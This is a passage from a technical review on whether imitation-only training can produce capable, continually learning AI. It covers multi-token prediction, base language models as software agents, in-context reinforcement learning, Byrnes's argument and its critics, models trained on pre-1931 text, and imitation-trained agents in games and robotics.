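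Another remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. This is still imitation-only training, because the targets come from a fixed dataset. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that on two-arm graphs, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100%. They also tried graphs that branch at every node, where the shortcut no longer works. Next-token training then improved with more data and larger models, but it usually still did worse than multi-token training.

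The gap on other puzzles varied widely. In Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% with next-token training to 65% with seven-token training. On logic puzzles whose values must satisfy many conditions at once, it rose from 10% to 87%. But *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five arms of length five, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that multi-token objectives made a model worse at predicting the next token in short stories.

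These experiments are stronger evidence against a claim about one training objective than against a claim about imitation. They also show why a model with a low average loss can still be incompetent. Suppose a model predicts a 1,000-token record perfectly, except for one decision where it guesses among five equally likely options. The guess adds $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ to the total loss, but only 0.0016 to the average loss per token. If the whole task depends on that decision, the model fails four times in five.

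*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that average loss can be a poor guide to a model's later performance. A better guide is whether the model gives good responses enough probability to appear in repeated samples, because further training or a checking program can then select them.

### Base models as agents

Until recently, researchers mostly tested base models on questions about agents' work instead of letting them act. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turned recorded tasks into such questions, usually with three worked examples in the prompt. The best scores among 14 base models were 90% for choosing a plan to install research software, 61% for choosing the next step in fixing a fault, and 30% for writing the exact next command in fixing a fault, although some of the commands marked wrong might have worked. Most of the questions continue someone else's successful attempt, so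 they don't show whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six base models as agents in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. The prompt looked like a log that alternated between thoughts, commands and the computer's replies. The model continued the log for up to 30 steps, while a program ran each command the model wrote and added the real result. The models' weights never changed. One test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software.

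With one of two agent programs, the results over eight attempts at each fault were:

| Base model | Average success per attempt | Fixed at least once in eight | Fixed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 faults |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 faults |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 faults |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 faults |

The best models can act on a goal that they have only read about. Their failures seem to depend on the task more than on chance. In eight attempts at each fault, MiMo fixed some faults every time and never fixed about 40% of them. If it had the same 37.7% chance of fixing every fault, it would have fixed about 98% of them at least once and almost none every time. The best base models succeeded in 27% of attempts on tests of terminal use and 29% on tests of web research.

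The models had some help. An instruction-tuned model took the first three steps of each attempt, and the researchers checked that these didn't reveal the solution. The program also gave a model one hint if it submitted its work without editing anything, and one if it kept repeating the same command. But the scores may understate what the models can do. On a sample of 100 faults, writing the log in JSON, a rigid data format, cut MiMo's success rate from 42% to 15% and Qwen3.5-35B's from 33% to 4%. A predictor has to recognise what kind of document it is continuing, so its success depends more on the log's format than a programmer's would.

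The models were particularly weak at recovering from failure. After a failed test, Qwen3.5-35B made a valid new edit in 32% of cases and MiMo in 28%, about half as often as the versions with further training. Many attempts also ended without a submission. We would expect this behaviour if the training text contains many finished solutions and fewer records of people responding to failure.

Qin, Huang and colleagues trained their own base model in five stages, so they could examine the effect of such records. After the second stage, which added questions, answers and instructions, 97% of the model's commands were valid, but it fixed only 10% of the faults. The third stage added records resembling agents' work. The share of faults the model fixed rose to 27%, and the share of attempts that produced a usable change to the code rose from 36% to 64%. During the last third of that stage, the share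 of faults fixed rose by more than four percentage points, while the average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics and code barely changed.

The third stage also quadrupled the length of text the model could train on at once, so the new records may not account for all of the improvement. But the result fits Malach's theorem, since records of agents at work contain the intermediate steps that finished programs leave out. If RL-trained agents produced those records, some of the behaviour that the base model imitated came from RL.

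## Whether an imitator can keep learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack it, since a language model normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one. When researchers ran base models as agents, each model tried to repair every software fault eight times, and nothing from the first seven attempts carried over to the eighth. An imitation-only model can't update its weights from its own attempts, so the fifth premise, that a frozen imitator can't keep learning, depends on how much a model can learn from its input alone and whether imitation can teach it to do so.

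### Copying the whole process of learning

Jang suggested that a model could learn to improve by studying examples of improvement. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested a version of this idea. They had noticed that models trained on recordings of skilled behaviour don't get better through trial and error, and suspected that this was because such recordings show nobody learning. So they ran an RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each run, from its first clumsy attempts until it had converged. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it:

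$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ numbers the runs, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, except that the history covers several episodes. Suppose the episodes in the input earned 2, 3 and 4 points. The agent that produced them was improving, so a model that accurately predicts what the agent did next might predict a policy that earns 5 points. If the model follows that policy, the better episode is added to its input, and the next policy it predicts should be better still.

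In the simplest navigation task, the agent starts in the middle of a dark room of 9 by 9 squares and has 20 steps to find a goal it can't see. It knows its own position and gets a reward for each step it spends on the goal. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer found the goal and then went straight to it in later episodes, with its weights frozen. A harder version hid a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of these had appeared in training, but the model performed almost optimally on a test set of mostly new tasks. A transformer trained only on expert episodes usually failed to explore. When both models started from a mediocre demonstration, the expert-trained one stayed near that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect. To learn this way, the model needed an input long enough to hold two to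 four episodes.

The transformer also needed fewer steps to learn than the RL algorithm it had copied, at least partly because each history it trained on showed faster progress than a single agent could have made alone. The RL algorithm ran up to 100 agents in parallel and pooled what they learned, but each history recorded only one of them. In another test, the researchers got a similar effect by keeping only every tenth episode of each history.

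None of this proves that the model learned a general way of learning. In a room with 81 squares, it could do well by walking over squares it hadn't tried and returning to the one that gave a reward. A test with a ten-armed slot machine is somewhat better evidence. During training, the rewards were more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and the researchers reversed this in the test. The model still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from, which favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has seldom tried. The model had evidently learned that rule, not just a habit of pulling odd-numbered arms, though the rule is very short.

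### Learning to guess the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning histories. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer contains recorded interactions with a task, a situation from the same task, and the best action in that situation. The model learns to predict that action from the interactions and the situation. On a new task, it starts with an empty record, samples an action from its prediction, adds the result to the record and predicts again.

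Nobody trained the model to explore, but on slot machines with five arms it explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose. The reason is that a good prediction reflects how uncertain the answer still is. If $\tau$ is a task and $D$ the record so far, a perfectly trained model outputs

$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s)$$

Suppose a prize is behind one of four doors. With no record, the model gives each door a probability of 1/4. If it opens the second door and finds nothing, the probability for each of the other three rises to 1/3, so it tries one of those. Once it finds the prize, it gives that door a probability of 1 and stops exploring. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes this procedure, called posterior sampling, in three steps: the model works out which tasks fit the record, draws one at random according to its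 probability, and acts as if that were the real task.

Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of their model matches posterior sampling exactly if it fits its training data perfectly and the recorded actions depended only on information in the record. The second condition rules out the hidden knowledge that causes auto-suggestive delusion. The method resembles counterfactual teaching because someone who knows the task provides the best action, while the recorded actions come from someone who doesn't know it.

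The model also did well in a dark room with 100 squares, on 20 goals absent from its training data. Given a record of random wandering that earned 1.1 points on average, it earned 61.5. It learned new goals faster than Algorithm Distillation did. In another test, it combined parts of expert demonstrations of two tasks, supplied in its input, into a route for a third. It could also explore better than the algorithm that had gathered its data. On slot machines whose arms followed a hidden linear pattern, it nearly matched a method that was given the pattern, although the algorithm that produced its training records did not use the pattern.

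The theory also shows where the method could fail. Over $K$ episodes of $T$ steps, with $S$ situations and $A$ actions, the total shortfall from the best possible policy is on average at most about

$$C\,T^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing by $K$ shows that the average shortfall per episode shrinks as the model gains experience, and that four times as many episodes halve the bound. $C$ is the largest ratio between how common a task is in use and how common it was in training. If a task makes up 20% of use but made up 1% of training, $C$ is at least 20. If it never appeared in training, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The 20 new goals show that a network can go somewhat further than the guarantee, at least to other squares in a familiar kind of room. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) develops a broader theory in which one algorithm gathers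 the record and another supplies the actions to imitate, but it too assumes that every environment has the same number of steps and the same possible situations, actions and rewards.

The method also requires knowing the best action for every training task. Lee and colleagues found that actions from RL agents worked almost as well as perfect ones, which makes the method more practical. But then RL solves the training tasks in both of these methods, and the transformer only imitates.

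### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that imitation can't teach a model to learn continually. He sets a high standard for continual learning, and his examples are AlphaZero, the human brain and a deep Q-network (an RL program that learns the value of each action in an Atari game). Each has one rule for choosing actions and another for permanently changing the system that chooses them. The second rule lets them start from almost nothing, build new knowledge on old, and find strategies that nobody has shown them. A longer input or a better filing system helps a model keep track of information, but Byrnes doubts that either could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a teenager into a leading expert.

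Byrnes starts with a thought experiment. A deep Q-network learns to play the game Breakout, beginning with random moves and improving over a million updates, while a transformer learns to predict its actions. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. If the Q-network continued for another ten million moves, it might discover ways of playing quite unlike anything it had done before. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to do the same.

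To keep up, the transformer would have to use its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input, to reproduce what happens as another network's weights change millions of times. Byrnes concedes that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program and using the recordings to identify the Q-network and its learning rule. But training a transformer searches only among the functions that a forward pass, one run through the network's layers, can compute. These don't include the true process, so training finds only the closest match. A practical system also can't run a vast number of large learning algorithms side by side to find the one that fits. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what such an algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, including the updates to its weights, and a system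 that does this is no longer an imitator.

One reader pointed out that a forward pass can carry out at most about as many steps of gradient descent as the network has layers. With 100 layers, a million updates would take 10,000 passes, even if each layer could perform a full update to a large network.

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a small number of updates. A language model could imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, since it has already read about category theory. But in his view, it couldn't imitate a person who spends years building a field that appears nowhere in its training data.

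Byrnes says his argument isn't meant to show that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much today's commercial models, which go through RL as well, owe to imitation. And if developers keep updating a model's weights from its own output, he counts that as a continual learning algorithm, whether or not it works well.

Byrnes is scornful of research on Algorithm Distillation, arguing that it confuses learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss may then need only two, but they have learned how to beat that boss, not how to learn. Byrnes suggests training the model on histories that stop well before the RL algorithm has finished improving, then checking whether the model surpasses the best play it has seen. Laskin and colleagues' main results can't settle this,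 because their histories continued until the RL algorithm had converged. Another reader reported that a small network trained to imitate a slot-machine algorithm for 50 steps kept learning until the 100th. This comes closer to the test Byrnes suggests, but the same short rule works at every step of that problem.

An imitator may not need the million updates in Byrnes's comparison either. A Q-network needs so many partly because it starts untrained and learns inefficiently. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer infers which task it is in, which can take a few episodes, rather than retracing another network's updates. But it can do this so quickly only because it has already learned in training what kinds of task are likely. The more serious part of Byrnes's objection concerns unfamiliar tasks, where the right answer may not be among the possibilities the model learned. If it isn't, no amount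 of experience in the model's input will help.

### Notes, stored activations and other networks

Critics replied that a language model doesn't have to do all its learning in one forward pass. It can write down what it has found, read its notes and continue, which removes the limit on the number of steps. It might record where to look first the next time a certain bug appears. The notes would have to be summaries, because a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries about 17 bits, and writing out a million 32-bit weights would take roughly 1.9 million tokens. But human experts also pass on a lot in summaries.

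Byrnes answered with another thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on data from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must understand matrices and how to multiply them, which in turn requires other ideas. Since the model's weights haven't changed, it must work through this chain again for every token it writes, using a fixed number of layers. Writing notes doesn't help, because the model can't understand them any better than the textbooks. A human student would also be lost at first, but after some weeks would find the same pages easy to read, because the student's brain would have changed.

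The critics' best answer is that a transformer stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and later tokens can look these up. Once the model has written a clear explanation of matrices, the stored results for that passage could make the concept available from then on, much as updated weights would. Byrnes objected that a result from a late layer can't reach an earlier layer, even when the model processes later tokens. The critic agreed, but pointed out that writing a word does carry a conclusion from the last layer back to the first. They therefore disagree about whether any short text could convey a new concept so efficiently that the early layers could use it at once, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

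The same critic thought current models were bad at writing such notes for themselves and wasn't sure that predicting text would ever teach them to do it well. RL, by contrast, could reward notes that turned out to be useful. If that is right, frozen language models may be able to learn a good deal after training, but perhaps not if they were trained only by imitation.

Others argued that the problem lies with transformers and not with imitation. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, describe a network that rewrites its own weights as it reads:

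$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

At each step, the network uses its current weights to choose a place in memory ($k_t$), a new value for it ($v_t$) and a learning rate ($\sigma(\beta_t)$). The update moves the value already stored there ($\bar v_t$) towards the new one. Ordinary training sets only the starting weights ($W_0$), which determine how the network later changes itself.

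Irie and colleagues trained such networks to learn image classification tasks from labelled examples in their input. With the usual training, a network that had learned one task tended to forget it when it learned another, which they call in-context catastrophic forgetting. They then changed the training objective to measure performance on old tasks as well as new ones. The resulting network retained both, and beat hand-designed methods on a standard test in which handwritten digits arrive two classes at a time. The tasks were small, and they acknowledge that their approach has limitations compared with methods built on large pretrained models. Still, supervised learning produced a network that could add new skills while preserving old ones, which suggests that it isn't limited to producing frozen transformers.

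Byrnes grants that a network with a large enough memory could in principle hold another learner's weights and update them, but doesn't believe training would ever find this solution. Byrnes also agrees that if engineers wrote down a family of learning algorithms, imitation could in principle identify which one a teacher was using. Given these concessions, the argument is a prediction about what training can find and doesn't establish a limit on imitation itself.

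Another critic asked why the same argument wouldn't have been just as convincing ten years ago as a case that a model couldn't do eight hours of a programmer's work, since the programmer has to learn their way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read billions of lines of code could do the job by combining what they knew, without learning anything new. This may be true, but as with the nut harvester, nobody can test it without first deciding which ideas are new.

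Byrnes supported the argument by citing an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models, for all their achievements, hadn't produced useful new concepts. That no longer holds as a general description of what AI systems can do. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang Jiaxin's newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, and that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years,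 said it introduces a completely new construction. The main argument survives, because these systems had been trained with RL and so aren't evidence about imitation alone. But if their weights stayed fixed while they worked, any new concepts they needed had to fit in their input, which Byrnes thought would not work.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can decide beforehand which ideas will be new to a model by setting a cut-off date for its training text. If a model has read nothing written after 1930, digital computers are new to it, and so is everything that depends on them. Researchers have to train such a model from scratch on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that when a modern model is asked to pretend it is 1930, later knowledge still influences its answers.

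*Introducing talkie* (Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In an experiment very close to Byrnes's thought experiment, the researchers put a few example Python programs in the input of several models trained on old text and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

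The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. The best came from Talkie, which was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet and wrote the function that decodes it. Talkie only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but this required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding.

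The result fits Byrnes's prediction that a model can't do much with a body of unfamiliar concepts in its input, but doesn't confirm it. A few sample programs provide much less instruction than a textbook, and a larger model might do better. The old text was also poor training material. Because of scanning errors, models trained on machine-read copies learned only about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Some simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

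Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Old books can have modern introductions, and some documents carry the wrong date. Talkie showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a check for such leaks based on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One part measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, and the other uses direct questions about the event. For models trained on historical text, the descriptions start to become less probable around the cut-off date, as they should. A correct answer about a later event reveals a leak. The check is itself biased, because a modern language model helped choose the events and scored the answers.

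Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on everything known by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin reports on an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about the thought experiment with a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop this further. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

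Some researchers think larger models would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but is structurally unable to come up with them. Very little experimental data pointed to general relativity, so Einstein can't have found it by looking for patterns in a large set of observations. Zahavy believes language models need a model of the physical world based on more than text, whereas Byrnes would attribute the failure to their frozen weights. Mullainathan's group found a similar failure in a simpler setting. They trained a model on orbits, then gave it several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each.

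A failure on the 1911 test would therefore be hard to interpret. It could come from frozen weights, a lack of physical experience, bad scans or a model that was too small. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. A success would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond the ideas in its training data, as long as no later material had leaked into that data. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a historical breakthrough and give the system a carefully filtered collection of everything known before it, which the system could train on and consult during the test. ARIA, a British research funding agency, instead proposes in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) that AI systems work out the rules of invented universes. Because these rules are made up for the test, they can't leak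 from old books.

A less spectacular experiment would test Byrnes's claim more directly. Researchers could take two copies of a model like Talkie, put a programming textbook in the input of one, and train the other further on the same book. They would then test both on problems that go beyond the book, with no limit on the notes the first could write. If the first stayed far behind the second, that would be good evidence that new concepts must get into the weights before a model can build on them. If the gap closed as the models grew, frozen weights would matter much less.

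## Generalist agents trained by imitation in games and robotics

Games and robotics test imitation more directly than text does, because it is easy to see whether an agent has crafted a tool or a robot has folded a shirt. But data for imitation are scarce, because videos of people playing games or cooking rarely include the button presses or joint movements that produced what they show. Developers have had to record the actions of other programs, infer the missing actions from video, or pay people to operate robots by remote control.

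### Gato

DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to train one network on a wide range of tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes it as a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into a single stream of tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. The same weights could caption a picture, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the task's demonstrator scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the tasks.

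Gato was trained only by imitation, but in the simulated control tasks it imitated specialist RL agents. Reed and colleagues also discarded episodes that earned less than 80% of the specialist's best sustained return. Gato is therefore a case of filtered distillation. It shows that one network can hold hundreds of policies, which makes it a generalist in the weakest sense, but RL had found those policies first. A network of the same size trained on Atari alone beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven the RL demonstrators were also below the human average. Gato reached the human average in only 23 games, probably because it had to share its capacity among so many tasks.

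The researchers held out four tasks from training to test how well Gato could learn new ones. They would have preferred to teach each task by putting demonstrations in the input, but the input held only 1,024 tokens, so they fine-tuned the weights instead. Earlier training on other tasks helped a smaller version of Gato learn to balance a pole and assemble parts, but it didn't help with the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights did better.

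The clearest benefit came on the real robot. Every stacking demonstration in the original data put a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Broad imitation had made the new task much easier to learn, but someone still had to demonstrate it. In a related test with new block shapes, fine-tuning on ten episodes was enough for Gato to match the agent that supplied its demonstrations. With 100 to 1,000 episodes, Gato became another imitator that outperformed its demonstrator.

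The later *RoboCat* (2023) fine-tuned an early version of its robot agent on a few demonstrations of a new task, let it practise on real robots, and added the results to the training data for the final version. In most families of simulated tasks, the final agent scored within 10% of specialists that had direct access to the positions of objects, while it had to work from camera images. Because some of the training data came from the agent's own behaviour, its success isn't evidence that imitation alone is enough.

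### Learning Minecraft from videos

Minecraft let researchers use human demonstrations on a large scale. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world and gather materials to make better and better tools. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected about 70,000 hours of suitable video from the internet, but the videos did not record the players' key presses or mouse movements.

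To recover the player inputs missing from the internet videos, the researchers paid people to play while software logged their inputs, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings. This network, called an inverse dynamics model, uses frames from both before and after an action. It's much easier to tell that a player has jumped than to predict that they are about to, and the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The researchers used it to label the internet videos, then trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled behaviour.

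The cloned policy could chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and explore villages. It sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions, but it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Some of this gap may reflect the goals of the people in the videos, because users had no way to ask the model for a table. The amount of data also mattered, since smaller models trained on less than 5,000 hours of play made no tables.

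Baker and colleagues then used RL to pursue one goal, a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for each item needed along the way. Starting from a random policy, RL achieved almost nothing. Even standing in front of a tree, a player has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get a log, and a policy that presses it half the time at random has a chance of about one in $10^{18}$. Starting from the cloned policy, RL got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces. The best results came from a policy that the researchers had first fine-tuned on videos of the early game:

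| Item | Agent after cloning and RL | Human players given the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

RL made the cloned agent much better at one long task, but the RL stage used about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or 217,000 hours of play, which is three times the length of the videos. The improvement over cloning could therefore come from the extra data as well as the different method. RL from a random start failed, which shows that RL needed the broad range of skills cloned from the videos to find any rewards to learn from. As with AlphaStar, the researchers also had to penalise the agent for departing from the cloned policy, because otherwise it forgot skills before it needed them.

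### One model for many games

Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent on 95 hours of recordings, then considered a large dataset for cloning play in a shooting game. The agent matched the game's built-in opponent at medium difficulty. Newer models learn from hundreds of times as much play across many games.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) built the largest such open dataset for *NitroGen*. Some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers trained a network to read these pictures, then hid them from the policy so that it couldn't simply read the actions from them. They also dropped segments in which the player did little, because the policy otherwise learned to do nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

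NitroGen looks at a single frame and produces a chunk of 16 actions by flow matching, a method that many robot policies also use. In training, the developers mix a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions $u$, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

$$x_u = (1-u)\,\epsilon + u\,a, \qquad \text{target} = a - \epsilon$$

To choose an action, the policy starts from new random noise and changes it in small steps along the predicted direction. If half the recordings show a left turn and half show a right turn, some noise samples lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, so the policy doesn't average the two.

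The model completed a fair share of 30 tasks, such as winning a fight or reaching a location, in ten commercial games without game-specific fine-tuning. It did about as well on randomly generated levels as on fixed ones that it might have memorised, so it could handle new situations within a game. This is a modest kind of generality, similar to ALVINN driving on a new stretch of road.

Magne and colleagues tested the model on new games by leaving one game out of the training data, fine-tuning the model on it, and comparing the result with a network trained from scratch. Both networks had the same design and learned the new game from the same recordings with the same amount of computation. The earlier training raised the rate of task completion by an average of 10% in one game and 25% in another. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would raise a success rate from 40% to 50%. With only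 30 hours of recordings from the second game, an action role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks peculiar to that game. Since the networks differed only in the earlier imitation, the gains must come from it, and it taught skills that many games share but very little about a game's own rules.

NitroGen can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, and Magne and colleagues suggest adding RL to address these limits. It also can't learn within a run, because it sees only the current frame. Giving it more frames didn't help in their tests.

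Yue and colleagues, whose work on causal confusion used a model called Pixels2Play, cover games played with a keyboard and mouse. Their first version, described in *Pixels to Play* (2025), handled relatively simple 3D games. The current one learned from over 8,300 hours of human play and makes 20 decisions a second on a home computer's graphics card. For their largest model, they found that the test loss, which measures how well the model predicts key presses, depends on the number of training frames $D$ as

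$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

More data can reduce only the second term. With 500 million frames, that term is about 0.018, and halving it again would take roughly 19 times as much data. By this measure the model's predictions were already close to the best possible, but it could still play much better. In a maze where the player must press three red buttons to open a door, the model often missed one. Telling it to press the red button greatly improved its success rate, so it could use a request, but only a simple one similar to those in training.

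Larger models also played somewhat better. In a hovercraft race that the researchers built, the model with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 36.8 seconds a lap, against 41.1 for one with 150 million, and was more consistent. The training data included this game, so the result applies to tasks the models had seen demonstrated. The released model's poor scores in the outside tests mentioned earlier suggest that its competence doesn't extend far beyond such tasks.

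Some failures came from implementation details rather than the learning method. Yue and colleagues traced part of the gap between good predictions and poor play to the use of different image-resizing code in training and during play. People couldn't see any difference between the resized images, but the model's outputs changed, which shows that distribution shift can begin before the agent makes a mistake.

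### Demonstrations in new homes

In robotics, the closest thing to a generalist trained by imitation is a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise a coffee cup and understand a request to pick it up. They then train it on robot demonstrations to produce movements, usually recorded while a person operates the robot remotely.

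Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, has built a series of these models, beginning with π0 in 2024. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how π0.6 works. The network receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction. It first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates a chunk of movements by flow matching. The robot carries out 50 commands a second, or 10,000 in the 200 seconds allowed for making an espresso. At that rate, acting in chunks helps greatly to limit compounding errors.

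The best evidence on how robots perform in new homes comes from the 2025 π0.5 paper. It reports that a mobile robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. That data included about 400 hours of demonstrations with mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, plus a much larger amount of data from other robots and the web. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes increased. With about 100, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on demonstrations from the test homes themselves.

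This is real generalisation to new environments, achieved without RL. Variety in the data explains it, which supports Jang's view that diverse data matter more than the training method. But the robot was doing kinds of chores that people had already demonstrated. Gao and colleagues warn that a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, so physical skill may not generalise as easily as knowledge about objects.

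### What practice added

The next model, π∗0.6, learns from its own attempts as well. After each one, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end for failure, so a faster success earns more. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate the remaining reward $V$ from what the robot sees. The advantage of an action then compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

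$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 100 steps to finish a shirt. Fifty steps later, it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. The developers label actions with a high enough advantage "positive" and the rest "negative", and train the policy to predict all of them with the label as an extra input. At run time, they set the label to "positive".

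This method follows Jang's recipe, but the user makes a better request, asking for decisions that improved the robot's prospects rather than a good result for the whole episode, which may have depended on luck. The method is RL because the labels come from a learned estimate of reward and many of the recordings come from the robot itself, even though the policy still only learns to predict recorded actions.

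Amin and colleagues compared π∗0.6 with a version that had the same initial training, including advantage labels on the demonstrations, but no practice. Practice more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

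The robots practiced little compared with their initial training, which used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Each attempt lasted no more than 200 seconds, so the practice took at most about 33 hours. It raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly needed more data and got slower after the first round, but ended up about twice as fast as it started.

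None of the policies in the comparison received an equal amount of fresh demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data on the task. But two findings suggest that the kind of data and the method mattered. On the easier laundry task, the demonstration-trained policy already succeeded nearly every time, and most of the gain was in speed, which people operating a robot remotely can't easily demonstrate if they can't reach it themselves. And when the researchers used the same practice data with a method that mainly copies the better actions, much like filtered imitation, the robot folded far more slowly, so learning from bad actions as well as good ones evidently helped.

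In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often folded it the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues used human corrections in some other tasks, but doubt that these are enough. Taking over from a robot disrupts its movement, and an operator can fix a large mistake more easily than a slight hesitation.

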